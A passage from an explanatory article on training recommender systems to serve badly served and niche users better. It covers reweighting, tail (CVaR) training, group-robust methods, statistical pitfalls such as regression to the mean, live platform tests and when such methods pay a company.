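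To prevent this, they added an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild the original. It will rebuild a user's reviews badly if the short list leaves out what was distinctive about them. Training then minimises

total loss = rating loss + w × (rebuilding loss for users + rebuilding loss for items)

The rating loss is an average over ratings, so active users count for more, while the rebuilding loss for users counts each user once. If w is 0, the model is the same as the original.

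Li and colleagues tested the method on reviews of videos, music and beer. They grouped users by how large the original model's errors were for them, then measured in stars how much the typical error fell. Negative figures mean predictions got worse.

| | Best-served 10% | Next 40% | Next 40% | Worst-served 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | −0.004 | 0.026 | 0.027 | −0.031 |
| Music | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.011 | −0.017 |
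| Beer | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.006 | −0.012 |

The changes for the best-served users could be chance, but the rest are statistically significant. Despite the paper's title, error rose for the worst-served tenth of users on all three datasets. The researchers call this "collateral damage" among people who are hard to satisfy anyway. Error fell for the middle 80%, which slightly improved the average, but the method fails Rawls's difference principle. All the changes are tiny, at most about 0.03 stars.

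Adding reviews at all made a much bigger difference. Compared with an older method that used only ratings, the review-based model cut the typical error on beer ratings from 1.04 stars to 0.67, and the users whom the older method had served worst gained the most. Both average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served users improved because the older method lacked useful information.

#### A gain that retraining can produce

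Li and colleagues also ran a check that most such studies lack. When they retrained the older method without changing it, results appeared to improve for the users it had served worst the first time and to decline for those it had served best.

Chance differences between training runs can produce this pattern. If every user's score is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5 in each run, users who scored 0.3 in the first run will average 0.4 in the second, a gain of 33%. Those who scored 0.5 will also average 0.4, a loss of 20%. The mean stays at 0.4, and nobody's recommendations have really changed. This effect would have raised the scores of the worst-served tenth in the table above, so their loss is probably real.

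### Giving badly served users more weight

In the 2023 thesis, Li tried a more direct method called cost-sensitive learning, which multiplies each user's loss by a weight:

total loss = Σ weight(u) × loss(u)

The weights decrease smoothly from the least mainstream user to the most mainstream. In the most extreme version, the least mainstream user counts 80 times as much as the most mainstream.

The difficulty is deciding which users are least mainstream. One measure is taste, or how much a user's items overlap with everyone else's. The other is utility, or the NDCG an unweighted model achieves for each user on items held out for this purpose. The table shows how NDCG changed with 80-fold weights based on each measure.

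| | Taste weights: all users | Taste weights: worst-served fifth | Utility weights: all users | Utility weights: worst-served fifth | Utility weights: fifth with the least common tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | −3.1% | −0.7% | +0.8% | +3.9% | +3.1% |
| Beer | −4.9% | −2.6% | −2.5% | +3.0% | −2.9% |
| Music | −4.1% | +3.7% | +0.1% | +5.5% | +0.2% |
| Musical instruments | −0.8% | +3.4% | +0.1% | +4.5% | +0.2% |

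Utility weights did better than taste-based weights on every dataset, both for the mean and for the worst-served fifth of users. Li attributes this to taste being a poor guide to who needs help. A capable model may already serve someone with unusual tastes well, so extra weight on that person is wasted. Definitions of unusual taste also differ. On the film data, two of the four that Li compared gave fairly even distributions, while the other two were skewed in opposite directions. Utility weights don't require a definition of unusual taste because they directly measure how poorly each user is served, whatever the cause.

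However, the worst-served fifth in the table contains the users for whom the unweighted model scored lowest on the test items, so chance alone would make them appear to gain. The music results seem to show this effect. From the worst-served fifth to the best-served, the changes were +5.5%, +4.0%, +2.0%, −0.2% and −5.2%, with almost no change in the mean. When Li grouped the same users by taste, the gain at the bottom nearly disappeared. Even taste weights, which made the music recommendations 4% worse overall, seemed to help the worst-served fifth.

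The gains grew as the weights became more unequal, which could mean they were real. But more extreme weights also move the model further from the original, so more users' scores will change by chance. The comparison did not include a retrained copy of the unweighted model, which would have helped settle this.

The film result is the most convincing because the average rose and the users with the least common tastes also gained. All five taste groups did worse on beer. The gains on music and instruments could be noise.

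Utility weights also need a reliable score for each user. Li found that scores based on one or two held-out items were noisy, and required at least five items per user in each of the training, validation and test sets. This excluded anyone with fewer than 15 past choices, including many of the light users a company might most want to help.

### Training on the tail

Li's weights stay fixed during training, but the worst-served users may change as the model learns. Tail training keeps track of them by minimising the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean loss of the worst-served fraction α of users. Engineers can write this as

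the smallest value, over all thresholds ξ, of ξ + (1/α) × average of max(0, lossᵢ − ξ)

Suppose ten users have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and α is 0.3. The three worst losses are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so the CVaR is 0.9. The formula gives the same answer at ξ = 0.7, because the excesses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their average over ten users is 0.06, and 0.7 + 0.06/0.3 = 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would give a higher value, 1.0.

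Suppose a change to the model lowers the three worst losses by 0.1 each and raises the other seven by 0.05 each. The CVaR falls from 0.90 to 0.82, but the average loss rises from 0.550 to 0.555, so the change is an improvement under tail training but not under ordinary training.

Every user above the threshold gets the same weight, whereas the squared penalty that Hashimoto and colleagues used gives the most extreme cases the most weight. But users near the threshold can switch between full weight and none as the model changes, which makes training difficult. In *Safe Collaborative Filtering*, Togashi, Oka and colleagues (2023) replaced the sharp cutoff with a gradual one. A user at the threshold gets a weight of 0.5. If the transition width is 0.1, a user whose loss is 0.1 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.84, and one whose loss is 0.1 below it gets 0.16. The gradual cutoff also lets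 computers update items in parallel, so each pass through the data takes about as long as with a standard fast method.

The researchers compared three kinds of training with α set to 0.3. The table shows recall, the share of a user's hidden items that appeared in the top 50 recommendations.

| | Average training | Tail training, sharp cutoff | Tail training, gradual cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, smaller dataset: all users | 47.0% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
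| Films, smaller dataset: worst-served 30% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| Films, larger dataset: all users | 52.8% | 50.3% | 53.1% |
| Films, larger dataset: worst-served 30% | 20.9% | 19.8% | 21.5% |
| Songs: all users | 35.4% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Songs: worst-served 30% | 9.5% | 7.8% | 9.8% |

Training for the worst-served users with a sharp cutoff made recommendations worse even for those users, partly because the training still hadn't converged after 50 passes through the data. A gradual cutoff improved both the average and the results for the worst-served users on all three datasets. Compared with a stronger method trained on the average, it matched the average on the song dataset and improved results for the worst-served users only slightly.

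Retraining alone would not produce these gains, because Togashi and colleagues identified the worst-served 30% separately for each method. But that group may contain different people under each method, so the comparison, like LinkedIn's inequality index, can't show whether users swapped positions.

### Training for known groups

If a company knows which groups it wants to protect, it can give more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Wen, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, did this for film and book recommendations, with users grouped by their taste for popular items. They smoothed each group's losses over time before adjusting the weights, because losses for small groups fluctuate between batches of data.

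In a simulation of ten rounds of recommendations and retraining, training for average performance left overall relevance steady, but the relevance of niche users' recommendations fell from 0.3 to 0.09. The three user groups supplied almost equal shares of the ratings, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the decline. However, the users' responses were generated by fixed rules about who likes popular films.

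In *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025) applied tail training to a transformer, a more recent type of model that predicts a user's next choice from their earlier ones in order. Like Hashimoto and colleagues' method, tail training needs no group labels. The table gives recall for films and books but NDCG for an online shop, so only figures for the same data are comparable.

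| Data and training | Niche users | Diverse users | Users of popular items | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, average | 0.193 | 0.261 | 0.457 | 0.356 |
| Films, worst group | 0.222 | 0.288 | 0.451 | 0.365 |
| Books, average | 0.153 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.130 |
| Books, worst group | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.146 |
| Shop, average | 0.214 | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.225 |
| Shop, tail | 0.225 | 0.228 | 0.256 | 0.239 |

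On films, niche users gained 15% and the majority lost about 1%, a very favourable trade-off. Everyone gained on books and in the shop. Niche readers were already the best-served group on books, so a company that assumed they needed help would have favoured the wrong people. When Wen and colleagues simply gave smaller groups more weight, niche readers' recall rose to 0.194 and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups more than doubled.

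Acharya and colleagues likewise found that taste was not the best basis for grouping. Training for the worst-served group raised niche shoppers' NDCG from 0.212 to 0.216 when the groups were based on taste and to 0.224 when they were based on the length of people's histories. Tail training, which used no groups, reached 0.228.

The shop results probably overstate the advantage of tail training, because the researchers tried ten values of α and kept the one with the best overall NDCG on validation data, while average training had no comparable setting. Tail training improved results for both niche users and users of popular items, but the gap between them widened slightly, from 0.026 to 0.031.

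### Where the old model was poor

*Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a gain that depends on a weak starting point. The study split users at the median for activity and for taste for popular items. Active niche users made up about a quarter of users but supplied 38–45% of the interactions. Adding data from these users to a training set improved recommendations on average across all users, usually more than adding data from any other group.

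The PAIR method gives more weight to active users and unpopular items. With a simple model, it raised recall by an average of 20.1%, and by 23.0% for niche users. With a stronger model, it raised overall recall by only 1.2%.

On one dataset of visits to places, PAIR raised the simple model's recall from 0.098 to 0.120, but the stronger model reached 0.181 without PAIR. For niche users, PAIR raised the simple model's recall from 0.120 to 0.140, while the stronger model's recall was 0.201. A company using the simple model could do far more for niche users by switching to the stronger model than by reweighting its data. PAIR also gives light users less weight, and the average for niche users does not show whether recall fell for the light users among them.

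Comparing a model with several rivals can make a trade-off look worse than it is. On film data, *BiCoRec* (2025) reports an NDCG gain of 8.5% on the niche part of the test and a loss of 10.7% on the popular part, but it measures each change against the best rival for that part, and the best rival differs. Compared with SASRec, a widely used model, the new model scored nearly twice as high on both parts (0.0102 against 0.0053, and 0.0067 against 0.0036). There was a real loss on fashion data, where the new model scored a third lower than SASRec on the popular part.

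### Live tests

There is less evidence from working platforms, and it mostly concerns light users rather than niche ones. *MARS* (2025) describes a system at Kuaishou that supplements light users' short histories with behaviour from more active users. In a two-week A/B test, light users' time in the app rose by 0.73%, a larger increase than the average across all users. The test showed no detectable change in how often less popular videos appeared, although borrowing from active users could have pushed everyone towards the same popular ones.

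*DeGRe* (2026) reports that a new ranking model at Taobao Flash Shopping raised the value of sales by 3.7% among existing users with rich histories and by 2.7% among new users, which widened the gap between the two groups.

Neither test shows a trade between light and heavy users, though the gains are in engagement rather than satisfaction.

### When it pays a company

Togashi and colleagues at the internet company CyberAgent argue that dissatisfied users are essential to growth and that losing them threatens a business. Whether that is true depends on how much those users are worth and how easily they leave.

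Suppose revenue is proportional to hours of use. Twenty heavy users spend ten hours a week each and have a 99% chance of returning each week, so they stay for 100 weeks on average and account for 20,000 hours in total. Eighty light users spend one hour a week each and have a 95% chance of returning, so they stay for 20 weeks on average and account for 1,600 hours.

A new ranker raises heavy users' hours by 1%, which adds 200 hours, but serves light users worse. If light users' chance of returning falls to 94.5%, the company loses about 145 of their hours and still has a net gain. If it falls to 94%, the company loses about 267 hours, more than the new ranker added. To choose between the rankers, the company would need a test large and long enough to detect a difference of half a percentage point in retention.

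Light users are worth more if some of them become heavy users later. In this example, a heavy user supplies 1,000 hours and a light user supplies 20, so if one light user in fifty eventually becomes heavy, the average light user's value roughly doubles. A subscription service has an even stronger reason to serve light users well, because they pay the same fee as heavy users and cost less to serve.

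The results from Liu and colleagues give a company a reason to keep active niche users even if it cares only about its average, because these users' choices improve other people's recommendations. This reason is much weaker for light niche users because they supply only 10–13% of the interactions.

Li notes that a company can choose weights to fit its business, for instance by favouring active users with unusual tastes, or very inactive users who might leave. The job-matching platform Wantedly Visit tried something similar in a live experiment in late 2025. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes how the platform moved users at risk of leaving higher in the rankings instead of simply maximising the number of matches, with a smaller boost for people who already appeared often in recruiters' rankings. About 6,600 users saw only the old version and 6,000 only the new one. If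 retention were near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between groups of that size would be about 1.7 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a change large enough to matter commercially.

Sometimes a company faces no trade-off, as when Meta's survey model raised both ratings and engagement. The incentive to serve users better is weakest when they keep using a service that serves them badly, or when better recommendations would add a lot of value but little activity, as for the niche fans in the PEAR example. This incentive also doesn't reflect costs to other people. Li warns that news recommenders that neglect unusual views could contribute to polarisation, which a company would not count when calculating hours and retention.
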